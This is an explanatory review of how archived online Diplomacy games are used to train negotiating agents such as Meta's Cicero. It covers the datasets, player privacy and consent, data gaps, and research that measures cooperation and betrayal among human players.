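# Online Diplomacy game records as training data for negotiating agents

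## The game, its records and why agents need human examples

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each of whom runs one of the great powers of Europe in the years before the First World War. Allan Calhamer finished designing it in 1954. The only element of chance is who gets which country. Before every turn the players talk in private and promise one another whatever they like, and then they all move at the same time. Enthusiasts began playing by post in 1963 and later by e-mail and on the web. The websites that host games also store every order and, in many cases, every message.

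Researchers use these stored games to train negotiating agents, meaning programs that talk to people, reach agreements with them and then act. The best known is Cicero, which a team at Meta trained on an archive of more than 125,000 games. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, December 2022) reported that Cicero had played 40 games in an online league, negotiating in plain English, and had scored more than double the human players' average. Programs for chess and Go have learned to beat the best people without seeing any human games, but a Diplomacy program needs human records, partly because of the game's rules.

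### Equal forces and borrowed strength

The map has 75 regions, and 34 of them are supply centres. A power may keep one army or fleet for each centre it owns. Every power starts with three units except Russia, which starts with four, and twelve centres start without an owner. Once the players have divided those twelve, a power can grow only by taking centres from another. A player who controls 18 centres, a bare majority, wins outright.

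Each game year has a spring turn and a fall turn. After negotiating, every player secretly writes one order for each of their units: hold, move to a neighbouring region, support another unit or, for fleets, carry an army across water. A player's full set of orders for the turn is that player's action. All players then reveal their actions at the same time.

Most of the game follows from two rules: all units have the same strength, and a region holds only one unit. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. France orders its army in Paris to Burgundy, and Germany orders its army in Munich to the same place. The armies are equally strong, so neither moves, which is called a standoff or "bounce". France can get in by ordering its army in Marseilles to support the move from Paris. The Marseilles army stays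 where it is and adds its strength, giving France two against Germany's one. But if Italy attacks Marseilles from Piedmont, the attack cuts the support and the armies from Paris and Munich bounce again, so Germany needs Italy's help to keep France out.

Players can also support each other's units. An Italian army may support an Austrian move, and Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008) adds that the Austrian player need not agree and cannot refuse. This cross-power support is the usual way to break a tie that neither side can break alone. The support order must name the exact move that the other player orders or it adds nothing, which is why players talk to each other.

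Calhamer (1975) writes in *Introduction to Diplomacy* that "nothing said is binding" in those talks. He argues that players still have reason to make agreements, because some will be kept and because a player without allies looks suspicious and invites a pre-emptive attack. A bargain that is too hard on one side will not last, he adds, because that side will break it. In his view, some of the best pacts are those in which two neighbours leave certain border regions empty, preferably regions that are not supply centres. A player who breaks such a pact captures no centre on the first move, and the victim has time to respond. The position on the board can therefore make a promise worth believing, even from a player one doesn't trust.

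People play Diplomacy in two main forms. In press games, players exchange private messages. In no-press games, also called gunboat, they submit only orders and can signal only through their moves. No-press is much easier to study because there is no language to model, but it still calls for cooperation. For example, two players may support each other's units for years of game time.

### Scoring a game that nobody wins

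Most games end without an outright winner. Under the official rules the survivors then share equally in a draw. Researchers mostly prefer sum-of-squares scoring, which rewards size. If player $i$ holds $C_i$ centres at the end, that player's score is

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}$$

where the sum runs over all seven players. Suppose four players survive with 12, 10, 6 and 6 centres. The squares are 144, 100, 36 and 36, which add up to 316, so the scores are about 45.6%, 31.6%, 11.4% and 11.4%. The leader has twice as many centres as each of the small powers and four times the score. An outright winner takes 100%.

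The seven players' scores always add up to 100%, so the average is one seventh, about 14.3%. Most experiments with Diplomacy agents use this as the baseline, because an agent that does no better than its opponents should average about that score. A score that would be poor in a two-player game can therefore be good in Diplomacy.

A player's score also depends on how the other players' centres are distributed. Six centres earn 11.4% in the example above but 18.6% in a game that ends 6, 6, 6, 6, 5 and 5. A small power can therefore raise its score by helping to reduce a leader's centre count, even if it captures nothing itself, which gives it another reason to cooperate.

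### What one turn leaves in a log

In an invented example from spring 1902, Austria has an army in Vienna, Italy has one in Tyrolia, Germany has one in Munich, and Bohemia, which borders all three, is empty. Austria writes to Italy, "Germany will try for Bohemia. Can Tyrolia support me in?" Italy replies, "Yes, ordering it now." Austria then orders Vienna to Bohemia, and Germany orders Munich to Bohemia. The result depends on the order Italy actually entered.

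| Italy's order to its army in Tyrolia | Result on the board |
|---|---|
| Support Vienna to Bohemia | Two against one: Austria enters Bohemia |
| Hold | One against one: a standoff, and Bohemia stays empty |
| Move to Vienna | A standoff in Bohemia, so the Austrian army is still at home and the Italian attack fails too |

The log of a press game records the positions, messages, orders and result, so anyone can compare each promise with the orders that followed. In the first row, Italy kept its word. In the third row, it attacked the player it had just promised to help, and only Germany's move to Bohemia saved Vienna.

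The middle row is harder to interpret. Italy may have lied, or it may have meant the promise and changed its mind after a message from Germany ten minutes later. It may also have made a mistake, since under the rules a unit with no order or an illegal order holds. The log records Italy's messages and orders but not its plans. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, had the same problem when they prepared the records for Cicero. They had previous messages and orders, the state of the board, the time since the last message and settings such as the length of a turn, but they had to infer what the players were planning.

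### How an agent chooses an action

A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in a given situation. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) puts the average at 26 valid orders per unit in Diplomacy, so a player with the maximum of 17 units has roughly $10^{24}$ possible actions. No program can list them all, so agents sample a small set of plausible actions and compare those.

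One way to get a policy is to train a model to predict what human players did. Researchers show the model positions from the game records and adjust it to give the highest probability it can to the actions the players chose. The result is called an imitation policy, and the method is known as behavioural cloning. The policy learns the players' bad habits as well as their good ones.

The other way is self-play, in which an agent improves by playing against copies of itself. It looks for actions that do better than its current choices, trains on them, and repeats. To tell what "better" means before the game is over it needs a value function, a model that estimates each player's expected final score from a given position. Anthony and colleagues write the value of an action $a_i$ for player $i$ in position $s$ as

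$$Q_i(a_i \mid s) = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i} \sim \pi_{-i}}\left[V_i\big(f(s, a_i, a_{-i})\big)\right]$$

Here $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of the other six players, $\pi_{-i}$ for their policies, $f$ for the rules that turn all the players' orders into the next position, and $V_i$ for the value function. The agent predicts what the others will do, works out the positions that would result, and averages the estimated scores.

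With made-up numbers for the Vienna example, Austria might expect a final score of 20% if its army gets into Bohemia, 15% if it bounces, and 17% if it stays home and does something safe. If Italy supports the move with probability $p$, then moving is worth $20p + 15(1-p)$, which beats 17 only when $p$ is above 0.4. Austria's best order therefore depends on how likely Italy is to support it. In self-play, Italy is a copy of the agent, so the agent learns the right $p$ for its copies, which may not be right for a person.

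### Why self-play is enough for chess but not for Diplomacy

This gap does no harm in a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. If self-play converges, it converges to an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. In these games, every equilibrium strategy also secures the best result that a player can guarantee against any opponent. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that a player using such a strategy in a balanced game will not lose on average, whatever the opponent's habits. With enough computing power, any finite two-player zero-sum game can be solved without human examples.

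The guarantee no longer holds once a player has a partner. There may then be many equilibria that work well for players who share them but badly for anyone who has learned a different one. The standard example is driving, which works if everyone keeps left or everyone keeps right, but a driver who has learned the opposite convention is dangerous.

In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) reproduced this in a simulation. They trained groups of ten agents to reach goals on a grid without colliding, and repeated the training 20 times. Some groups came to drive on the left and others on the right. An agent moved into a group with the opposite habit earned much less than it had in its own group. They then gave new agents 20 observations of the group they were going to join, two for each of its members, and trained them on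 a mixture of self-play and imitation. These observations were far too few to teach driving by imitation alone, but the agents could learn that skill through self-play, and the observations were enough to show them which side of the road to use.

Language is the clearest example. In another of their experiments, a "speaker" uses one of 20 symbols to tell a "listener" which of three landmarks to go to. Each landmark needs a different symbol, so there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible codes. All work equally well, provided the listener has learned the same code as the speaker. Pairs that had trained together did well, but agents that had trained separately could not communicate with each other. The number of possible languages is vastly larger than 6,840, so an agent that develops one with copies of itself has no reason to arrive at English.

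The existing groups in these experiments were other trained agents, not people, and the partners' interests coincided, which in Diplomacy they only partly do. The evidence from Diplomacy itself is more telling. The 2021 paper by Bakhtin and colleagues describes DORA, an agent that learned no-press Diplomacy by self-play with no human data. In a two-player version of the game it beat top human players. In the seven-player game the researchers trained it twice, changing only the random seed, and then seated one agent from each run with six copies from the other. The lone agents scored 7.5% and 3.2%, against the 14.3% that equals would get. Weakness can't explain both numbers: if one run had simply produced a worse player, the better one should have done well as the outsider. The authors' explanation is that the runs had settled on different conventions. Two allies who attack a third have to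 agree on which unit moves and which supports, and either choice works as long as both make the same one. (DORA also scored only 11% among six copies of SearchBot, a strong agent built on human games.)

Diplomacy agents need human examples because players depend on each other's help, not because the game has many players. Self-play produced a superhuman agent for six-player poker, where the rules forbid collusion and players often fold until only two are left.

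Brown and colleagues grant that, in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, agents have been prepared for human partners without human records, by training with a wide variety of artificial partners. They doubt that this extends to language, because the space of possible conventions is huge and symmetric. Swapping the meanings of any two words throughout a language produces another that works just as well, so a sample of invented languages is unlikely to contain English. This argument seems right for press games. It is weaker for no-press games, where the board rules out many conventions and the case for human data rests more on results like DORA's.

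### Humanlike and human-compatible

Human examples could help make an agent *humanlike* or *human-compatible*. A humanlike agent chooses and writes what people would in the same situation, and one test is how well it predicts their moves. A human-compatible agent does well in games with people, including as a partner they will work with. An agent that plays better than any person but follows human players' conventions can be compatible without being humanlike. An imitation policy that repeats a beginner's blunders is humanlike, but nobody would want it as an ally.

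Brown and colleagues recall that in earlier no-press experiments, several players said they had tried to work out which opponent was the program so that they could attack it, though they mostly could not tell. Against such opponents, an agent that plays in a recognisably strange way may lose its allies for that reason alone, even if its moves are sound.

Two questions remain. What can we learn about how people cooperate, trust and deceive one another from records that contain their promises and orders but not their plans? And if designers tie an agent to human examples and then train it to win, does it stay humanlike or become only compatible with the people it plays with?

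## Choosing and obtaining a set of recorded games

Most research on Diplomacy uses four sets of recorded games, which differ greatly in size and in what outsiders can access. The largest set with messages is private, and the public sets are small or leave out the messages.

Meta got its records from webDiplomacy.net, a free site whose owners and moderators are unpaid. Bakhtin and colleagues report that this WebDiplomacy corpus has 125,261 games, 40,408 of which contain messages, for a total of 12,901,662 messages. *No Press Diplomacy Dataset* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2024) lists a larger set of more than 150,000 games, with moves only. Paquette, Lu and colleagues had used this set in a 2019 paper to train an imitation policy.

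The other two sets came from research on deception. Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2016) released *Diplomacy Betrayal Dataset*, which contains part of the material behind their 2015 paper, *Linguistic harbingers of betrayal*. That paper drew on 249 games and about 145,000 messages. Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020) released *Diplomacy*, which contains 17,289 messages from 12 games. In the accompanying paper, *It Takes Two to Lie*, they explain that players labelled messages for truthfulness as they sent and received them.

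| Set | Games | Messages | Messages per game | Labels | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebDiplomacy corpus | 125,261 (40,408 with messages) | 12,901,662 | about 319 | None for honesty or betrayal | By agreement only |
| Paquette and colleagues | Over 150,000 | None | None | None | Public catalogue entry with a link to the project's repository |
| Niculae and colleagues | 249 in the study | About 145,000 in the study | about 582 | Betrayal or lasting friendship | Public, but only 500 excerpts without readable text |
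| Peskov and colleagues | 12 | 17,289 | about 1,441 | Sender's intent and recipient's belief | Public, with full text |

The averages count everything all seven players wrote. Seven players make 21 pairs, so 319 messages per game is about 15 per pair, compared with about 69 per pair in the 12 games of Peskov and colleagues. Cicero alone sent and received an average of 292 messages in each of its league games, nearly as many as all seven players exchanged in an average game from the archive. Many of the archived press games must therefore contain few messages, and a game with only one message still counts as containing dialogue.

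### Which question each set suits

Only the WebDiplomacy corpus is large enough to train an agent that writes its own messages. The Cicero team set aside 20,563 of its messages to check the model during development, which is more than the entire dataset from Peskov and colleagues. The corpus also links messages to orders, so a model can learn how what players say relates to the moves they make.

Someone who wants to build an agent for no-press games, or to study conventions such as standard openings, can start with the move records of the 150,000 games. It would help to check whether each game was played without messages or had them removed afterward, because the two kinds of record look the same. Players in a press game may have spent an hour arranging a support order, whereas players in a no-press game could coordinate only through the board.

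The release by Niculae and colleagues is useful for studying how the tone between two players changes before one betrays the other. Half of its 500 excerpts end in betrayal. To protect the players, the researchers replaced each message with measurements, such as its number of words and requests, a politeness score from 0 to 1, and lists of common words in random order. They also shuffled the messages within each in-game season. The data can be used to test whether betrayers become more polite, but not to train a negotiator, because without word order "you attack me" can't be distinguished from "me attack you".

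The set from Peskov and colleagues is the one to use for studying lies, because it records whether the sender meant each message, which the log of an ordinary game does not. In one example, Russia opens the game by proposing an alliance to Turkey and marks the proposal as a lie, while Turkey marks it as true. Each message comes with its season and the two players' scores. The listed fields do not include orders, so a study of broken promises would also need the separate game information that Peskov and colleagues offer with their code.

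USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* reports on a later set of 24 games between people and Cicero, with more than 27,000 messages. The games can show how people treat an agent, but they would be a poor source for imitating people because a program wrote some of the messages.

### How webDiplomacy prepared its messages

Private messages can contain names, addresses and personal stories, and attackers can sometimes get a language model to reproduce text from its training data. Brown and colleagues describe what webDiplomacy did about this before handing over the records. It removed the identities attached to the accounts and ran a program that blanked out personal details. As a check, people redacted 100 games by hand, and the program caught everything they had marked. (This is what 100% recall means. It gives no indication of how much harmless text the program also removed.)

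The result is encouraging, but 100 games is a small sample. If the program missed something in 3% of all games, a random sample of 100 would include none of those games about one time in twenty, and 3% of the 40,408 games with messages is about 1,200 games. The hand check also can't reveal details that the human readers overlooked. Brown and colleagues don't say whether the programmers had adjusted the program on those same 100 games, which would weaken the test.

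The records are also pseudonymous, not fully anonymous. The researchers calculated a skill rating for each account, so the data must show which games belong to the same account. Anyone who recognised a player in one game, perhaps from their phrasing, could identify that player's other games in the set.

The dialogue model also learned to write the marker that replaced redacted details, and the team had to block it. They added filters for web addresses, e-mail addresses and common names in case the model produced any that the redaction had missed. During Cicero's live games, the site applied the same redaction to incoming messages before they reached the agent.

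### What other researchers can get

Brown and colleagues say that they will not release the messages publicly and that only the paper's authors had access to them, solely for that research. Meta did, however, offer the messages to selected outsiders. Meta AI's *Request for proposals* (2022), which opened on 15 November of that year, promised successful applicants access to over 40,000 games with nearly 13 million messages.

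Applicants had to come from an accredited academic institution or a legally recognised non-governmental organisation, which ruled out companies and independent researchers. They had to submit a one- or two-page summary and a plan with outcomes within a year. The topics Meta suggested included negotiation, theory of mind and AI safety. The deadline was 24 February 2023. Meta AI's *Request for Proposals*, the company's index of such calls, still listed this one as open in May 2026, but nobody had updated the listing, so it is weak evidence that Meta still takes applications.

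Outsiders can use the public materials to inspect how Cicero works and check the reported results, but not to retrain its dialogue model on the original messages. Meta AI announced in *CICERO* (2022) that it had released the code, and directed researchers who wanted the data to the request for proposals. Bakhtin and colleagues also deposited a public 52.7 MB file of the data behind the paper's figures and tables.

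The more promising route today is to ask webDiplomacy. In a note dated 2 June 2025 on its *Donations* page, the site says it has given research organisations redacted and anonymised messages under strict, time-limited non-disclosure agreements. These agreements protect the players but make the research harder to check. A team whose access has expired may be unable to answer questions about its own training data, and a second team may be unable to get the same copy.

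### What the players had agreed to

The public record shows that players had some notice of AI research, but not that they agreed to the use of their private messages.

In September 2019, a site administrator posting as peterwiggin (2019) told players in *AI bots on webDiplomacy* that the site's bots used a model from Mila, a research institute in Montreal, and that such models learn from examples. According to a reply in the same thread, the bots were not learning at the time, "but we are still gathering data". In a later announcement, webDiplomacy's owner told players that Meta's research group was paying for a new design of the site. He listed several Diplomacy papers and invited comments on the new code, but did not mention handing over messages. Brown and colleagues say the site also notifies users that it takes part in AI research.

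A general notice of this kind is much weaker than consent. A player who read that researchers were training bots on Diplomacy could reasonably assume they were using only the moves, since the bots of 2019 played without messages. The notices also came too late for anyone who had already stopped playing. The ten site rules in webDiplomacy's *Rulebook* cover cheating, abuse and the use of other people's accounts, but not research.

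For two decades the site also told its users that it did not believe it right to "sell your private data to third parties". The 2025 note on the same page says that the owner wrote this as a student, that the policy has become hard to sustain, and that providing messages to researchers helps to fund the site. Whether the arrangement with Meta broke this promise depends on whether a message is still "private data" once the names are removed. The more natural reading seems to be that it is, and a player who wrote to an ally in confidence would probably agree, though the site could argue otherwise.

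Children may have written some of the webDiplomacy messages, since the site welcomes school groups and advises teachers to monitor what their students write, especially teenagers. Brown and colleagues don't mention excluding classroom games. By contrast, the players recorded by Peskov and colleagues knew about the research while they were playing. In one example, Russia apologises to Turkey for an earlier attack and adds, "It's cool we got to do this study huh?" Their consent is clearer, but people who know that researchers will read their messages may play differently.

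### What is missing from the logs

The WebDiplomacy records show how much time passed between messages but not when each turn began or ended, so Brown and colleagues could only roughly estimate how long a player had left when writing. Their model for timing messages often scheduled them after the deadline or too close to it for the recipient to answer. They eventually used the model only to decide whether to write, and sent the message after 15 seconds or once the agent had finished planning, whichever was later.

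The same gap limits research on trust. Players might lie more in the last minute, when the other side has no time to check a promise. Researchers can't test this precisely with the corpus, because they can't tell exactly which messages were sent in that minute.

Much of the conversation is about things outside the log, such as players' personal lives, earlier or future games, and problems with the website. A model trained on such talk will produce more of it without any facts behind it, so Cicero might refer to a previous game that never took place. The team blocked about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "previous game". Researchers also face the problem that an alliance may have a cause the log doesn't show. webDiplomacy forbids people who know each other from playing together in public games but encourages friends to play in private ones, so two friends who never attack each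 other may look like strangers who have built up trust.

Brown and colleagues also found many offensive, hateful and aggressive messages. Ordinary filters don't work well for Diplomacy, because "Let's attack France" is a normal message. They extended an existing list of offensive words by searching the corpus and by prompting the model to complete insults. The resulting filters caught only three or four of about 1,300 messages that the model generated from Cicero's own games. The model seldom produced abuse in a peaceful conversation, but abuse was easy to provoke.

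The messages are also biased toward masculine pronouns. When the researchers searched for forms of "he", "she" and "they", 75% of the matches were masculine and 1% were feminine. The other 24% were forms of "they", some of which must refer to groups. These figures measure how players refer to one another, not how many were men or women. People who see only "France" on the screen may write "he" out of habit. Cicero learned this pattern and overused masculine pronouns for its opponents.

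### Too few endings

A corpus of nearly 13 million messages may be large enough for learning to write like a Diplomacy player, but it is much less adequate for training a value function, which has to learn from final scores. Each game has many messages and turns but only one outcome. Brown and colleagues count about 100,000 final outcomes in the corpus and call each one an extremely noisy guide to the value of an earlier position.

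A rough calculation with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose that players in similar positions go on to final scores with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The standard error of their average is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{20}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of games. Getting it down to one point takes 400 games from similar positions, and a choice between two good actions may turn on less than a point. There are plenty of games with the same first turn, but after a few years of game time hardly any two boards are alike. A neural network can pool what it learns from boards that merely resemble each other, so the requirement isn't literally 400 copies of every position. It still has to separate a small effect of one turn from everything that happened afterwards.

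The team therefore used self-play to generate more games, while keeping the play close to that of humans. In simulated games against six imitation agents, Cicero averaged 32.0% with the value function trained through self-play and 25.8% with one trained only on human games. The difference may not be exactly the same in games against people, but it suggests that the shortage of outcomes noticeably weakened the value function trained on human games alone.

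### Ratings and the people behind them

The players in the corpus range from beginners to experts. To tell them apart, Brown and colleagues calculated Elo ratings for the accounts, following a procedure from a 2020 paper on no-press Diplomacy by Gray, Lerer and colleagues. Elo ratings come from chess. In the standard version, the expected result of player A against player B is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

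where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two ratings. Equal players expect 0.5 each, and a player who is 200 points ahead expects about 0.76. Players gain points when they do better than expected and lose them when they do worse. The formula is for two players, but one can treat a seven-player game as 21 pairwise contests and count the player with the better final result in each pair as the winner.

The researchers then divided players by rating into five bands of roughly equal size, with band 5 the highest. The model received the player's band along with each message it had to learn. When Cicero played, the team always set the band to 5 so that it would imitate the better players.

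Five bands are coarse, since band 5 includes both champions and players who are only just better than four fifths of the site. This matters for negotiation because the top 5% of players sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average. If everyone played the same number of turns, that 5% would have written about one eighth of all messages, and the rest would have come from players who talk too little by the experts' standards. The team concluded that an agent that copied the usual message frequency would miss chances to coordinate, and added rules that made Cicero write more often.

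Ratings also belong to accounts, which don't always match individual players. webDiplomacy encourages players who are going away to let someone they trust log in and enter orders for them. The site bans second accounts, but moderators presumably don't catch every one. They consider cancelling a game only if they find at least two cheats in it. If one person ran both Austria and Italy, the record would show the two powers cooperating perfectly and keeping every promise to each other.

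### Checks before using an archive

A researcher who has found a suitable set should make several checks before training anything on it.

- Confirm that the players are people. webDiplomacy has hosted bots since at least 2019, and its 2025 note mentions bots that also negotiate. A recent copy of its database may contain a good deal of machine-written text, including the 5,277 messages that Cicero sent in its league games.
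- Select the right form of the game. The site offers other maps, for as few as two players, and games in which players may write only to everyone at once. A study of private negotiation should leave these out.
- Compare the length of turns with the intended use. Cicero had five minutes per turn, while other games on the site allow a day or more, and people write differently when they have a day.
- Replay some games from the recorded orders and see whether the resulting positions match the log. If they don't, a kept promise may look like a broken one.
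- Look for the same game in two sets. webDiplomacy has worked with Mila as well as Meta, so the 150,000 games of moves and the WebDiplomacy corpus may overlap. A model tested on games from its own training data will seem better than it is.
- Keep whole games, and preferably all games from the same account, on one side of the division between training and test data. Otherwise the model can score well by remembering a particular player's phrases.
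- Ask the site which terms players had accepted when they wrote the messages, and whether classroom games are in the copy. An ethics board will want to know both.
- Read the licence for what happens at the end. A time limit on the data may or may not extend to a model trained on it, and the researcher needs to know whether a paper can quote a message or release the model's weights.

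## Measuring cooperation and betrayal in the records

Orders are easier to count than promises because a support order names the unit it helps and what that unit is supposed to do. A program can therefore search 100,000 games and find every time one player's unit supported another's. Researchers have defined several measures based on these orders. In *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015) used them to identify allies, then studied how the allies wrote to each other before one attacked the other.

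### Three measures of one support order

The broadest measure is cross-power support, which counts every order by which one player's unit supports another's. A cross-power support for a move is *coordinated* if the other player ordered that move. A support is *effective* if the result would have been different had the supporting unit held instead. Paquette, Lu and colleagues introduced effective support in *No Press Diplomacy* (2019), and Bakhtin and colleagues also counted coordinated supports when they analysed Cicero's league games.

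Suppose England has an army in Belgium, Germany has one in Ruhr, and France has one in Burgundy, which borders both regions. France orders Burgundy to support an English move from Belgium to Ruhr. This counts as a cross-power support whatever England and Germany order, but the other two measures depend on their orders.

| England's army in Belgium | Germany's orders | Result | Coordinated? | Effective? |
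|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves to Ruhr | Ruhr holds | Two against one: England takes Ruhr | Yes | Yes |
| Moves to Ruhr | Ruhr holds, and Munich supports it | Two against two: England fails | Yes | No |
| Moves to Ruhr | Ruhr moves to Kiel, which is empty | England enters Ruhr unopposed | Yes | No |
| Holds | Ruhr holds | Nothing moves | No | No |

To test for effectiveness, a program replays the turn with Burgundy holding. In the first row, England's attack would then fail, so it needed the French support. In the second row the attack fails either way, and in the third it succeeds either way. France gave England the same help in all three rows, so a low count of effective supports doesn't mean that players were half-hearted allies. Coordination is better evidence that two players had an understanding, although France could also have guessed England's move.

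None of these measures captures whether the supported power wanted the help. Suppose Austria and Italy have agreed to bounce in Tyrolia so that it stays empty. If Germany's army in Munich supports Austria's move, Austria enters Tyrolia against its wishes, and Italy may well think Austria cheated. Germany's order counts as cross-power, coordinated and effective, but its purpose was to break up an alliance.

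The measures also miss cooperation that needs no support order, such as Calhamer's pacts to leave border regions empty. Anthony and colleagues correct a smaller omission by including supports for units that stay where they are. They count such a support as successful if the other player didn't order the unit to move.

### Support with and without messages

Paquette and colleagues compared press games, no-press games and public-press games, in which players could write only to everyone at once.

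| Form of game | Cross-power share of all supports | Effective share of cross-power supports |
|---|---|---|
| Press | 14.4% | 23.6% |
| Public press | 11.8% | 12.1% |
| No-press | 14.7% | 7.7% |

Players supported each other about as often in games with private messages (press) as in games without them (no-press), but their supports were three times as likely to be effective in press games. Multiplying the two columns gives effective cross-power supports as a share of all support orders, which is 3.4% in press games and 1.1% in no-press games.

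Paquette and colleagues conclude that people cooperate more effectively when they can communicate. This is plausible, since an order to support a move is wasted unless it names the right move. But the comparison isn't an experiment, because players chose which form to play, and those who like to negotiate may differ from those who don't. The public-press figures also come from only 1,290 games, compared with 105,266 press games and 33,279 no-press games.

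Paquette and colleagues point out that players in no-press games, which don't allow messages, use orders as signals. They may propose an alliance by supporting a unit that nobody is attacking, or even submit an impossible order to suggest a target. A support can therefore be "ineffective" on the board that turn and still work as a signal, so some of the gap between 23.6% and 7.7% probably reflects players using supports to communicate.

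In Cicero's league games, Bakhtin and colleagues found that the human players gave an average of 6.9 cross-power supports per game, of which 4.8 were for moves. They also counted 3.5 coordinated and 1.7 effective supports per human player, but these two figures include supports received as well as given, so dividing them by the first two would not give a success rate. (Cicero's own supports were less well coordinated than those of the people it played.)

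### From single orders to alliances and betrayals

Anthony and colleagues measure hostility as well as help. In their terms, one player intrudes on another by ordering a unit into a region where the other has a unit, by entering a supply centre the other owns, or by staying in such a centre in the fall. Successfully supporting or convoying someone else's intrusion also counts. Two players are in conflict on a turn if either intrudes on the other. The *peace proportion* is how often two players were not in conflict when they could have been. The *peace correlation* is the correlation between conflict on one turn and conflict on the next, which is high if alliances and wars tend to last.

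These averages describe a whole set of games, but to study betrayal, Niculae and colleagues had to follow individual pairs of players. They counted supporting the other player's unit as a friendly act. Hostile acts included invading the other's territory and supporting the other's enemy. They ignored ambiguous orders, such as two moves into the same empty region, because allies sometimes arrange a bounce.

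A pair counted as friends if they had exchanged at least two consecutive acts of support over at least three seasons, with no more than five seasons between one act and the next. A friendship ended in betrayal if at least two hostile acts followed. The player who committed the first was the betrayer, and the other was the victim. If both attacked in the same season, that counted as two betrayals.

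Friendships were about five times as likely to turn into hostility as the reverse. The chance that a friendship would end fell from 35% after two seasons of mutual help to 23% after ten or more. Players who had fought for two seasons had a 7% chance of making peace, which fell to 5% after more than ten.

Older friendships are less likely to end in betrayal, so simply comparing betrayals with lasting friendships would partly compare young friendships with old ones. Niculae and colleagues therefore matched each of their 250 betrayals with a friendship that had lasted about as long, had reached about the same point in the game, and was never followed by an attack. After matching, they found no significant difference in length or timing between the two groups.

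Some of the friendships that were never followed by an attack may have lasted only because the game ended before one of the players was ready to strike. This would make the two groups more alike and any difference in language harder to find.

### How betrayers and victims wrote

In one of the paper's examples, Germany proposes a joint campaign and offers its support. Austria replies, "Sounds like a perfect plan! Happy to follow through," thanks Germany warmly, and then invades German territory.

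To see whether such messages give anything away, the researchers measured:

- the share of positive, neutral and negative sentences
- politeness and the number of requests
- planning words, such as "next" and "thereafter"
- words that mark claims, reasons, comparisons and other links in an argument
- expressions of opinion or suspicion
- the number and length of messages

They used only messages from before the pair's last friendly act, when the victim was still helping the betrayer.

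Future betrayers were more positive than their victims (p = 0.008) and than players in the matched friendships (p = 0.001). Victims used more planning words than betrayers (p = 0.03). The two players also sent different numbers of messages (p < 0.001). Victims were slightly less polite, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.09). Expressions of opinion and suspicion did not differ significantly.

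The researchers tested about 16 features, and on average one in twenty would fall below p = 0.05 by chance. The results for the number of messages and the betrayers' positive tone are therefore more convincing than the result for planning words.

Niculae and colleagues also argue that lasting friendships are balanced, whereas doomed ones are lopsided. Science News' *A few key signs betray betrayal* reports that one of the researchers, Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, considered the shift in balance more important than the individual clues. The evidence for balance is weaker than it looks, because a lasting friendship has no betrayer or victim and the researchers assigned these roles arbitrarily. Even if one player in every lasting friendship were much more cheerful than the other, assigning the roles at random would make the differences cancel out on average, and the group would look balanced.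 The comparison shows that betrayers write differently from victims. To show that lasting friends write more alike, researchers would have to compare the size of the gap in each pair, ignoring which player had which role.

### How well the language predicted betrayal

The researchers then trained a classifier to predict from one season's messages whether the friendship would end in betrayal. They had 663 seasons from betrayals and 712 from lasting friendships, so always guessing "lasting" would be right 52% of the time. The classifier was right 57% of the time. They kept all the seasons from a game together when dividing the data, so the model couldn't score well by recognising a game it had already seen.

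The final features all came from the potential betrayer's messages. Positive sentiment and more sentences per message pointed to betrayal, while planning words, negative sentiment and words that connect the parts of an argument pointed to no betrayal.

A second classifier looked only at friendships that did end in betrayal and had lasted at least four seasons. It had to pick out the season just before the last friendly act, about two seasons before the attack. An average season took nine days in these games, so this would be more than two weeks' warning. But only 14% of the seasons were of this kind, and accuracy would be misleading because a model that never raised the alarm would be right 86% of the time. The researchers instead used the F1 score,

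$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where $P$ is the share of alarms that are correct and $R$ is the share of true cases the model catches. A model that raised the alarm every season would have $P = 0.14$ and $R = 1$, for a score of about 0.25. Theirs scored 0.31. Of its false alarms, 39% came within two seasons of the last friendly act, so some of them may have been early rather than wrong.

As the attack approached, betrayers became more positive but less polite, while victims became more polite, made more requests, and used more planning words. Victims were now the more polite partners, although betrayers were slightly more polite on average over the whole friendship. Such averages hide this kind of change. *It Takes Two to Negotiate* (2023), which also studied Diplomacy messages, similarly found that models predicted the consequences of conversations better when they accounted for how the players'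 relationship was changing.

Both classifiers did better than chance, but not by enough for a player to rely on them. Niculae and colleagues also say that the classifiers outperformed the human players, who failed to see the betrayals coming. This comparison is unfair because, by definition, a victim in this dataset had recently helped the betrayer. Players who noticed the danger and stopped helping, or attacked first, don't appear as victims of that betrayal. Some of those who do appear may have had suspicions but decided that the alliance was worth the risk. Selecting victims this way may also have removed the most obvious warnings, in which case betrayal is generally easier to detect from players' language than 57% suggests.

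### What a change of tone means

Niculae and colleagues mostly treat the cues as signs that betrayers unintentionally reveal their plans. They speculate that betrayers are extra positive because they are overcompensating for the coming betrayal. A drop in planning words would also fit this interpretation, since someone who intends to attack next year has little reason to discuss the year after.

The messages might also help cause the betrayal. The researchers suggest that a partner who keeps making plans and requests strains the friendship, and that rude requests may make an ally seem less worth keeping. If so, the betrayer may not have been planning anything when the tone changed.

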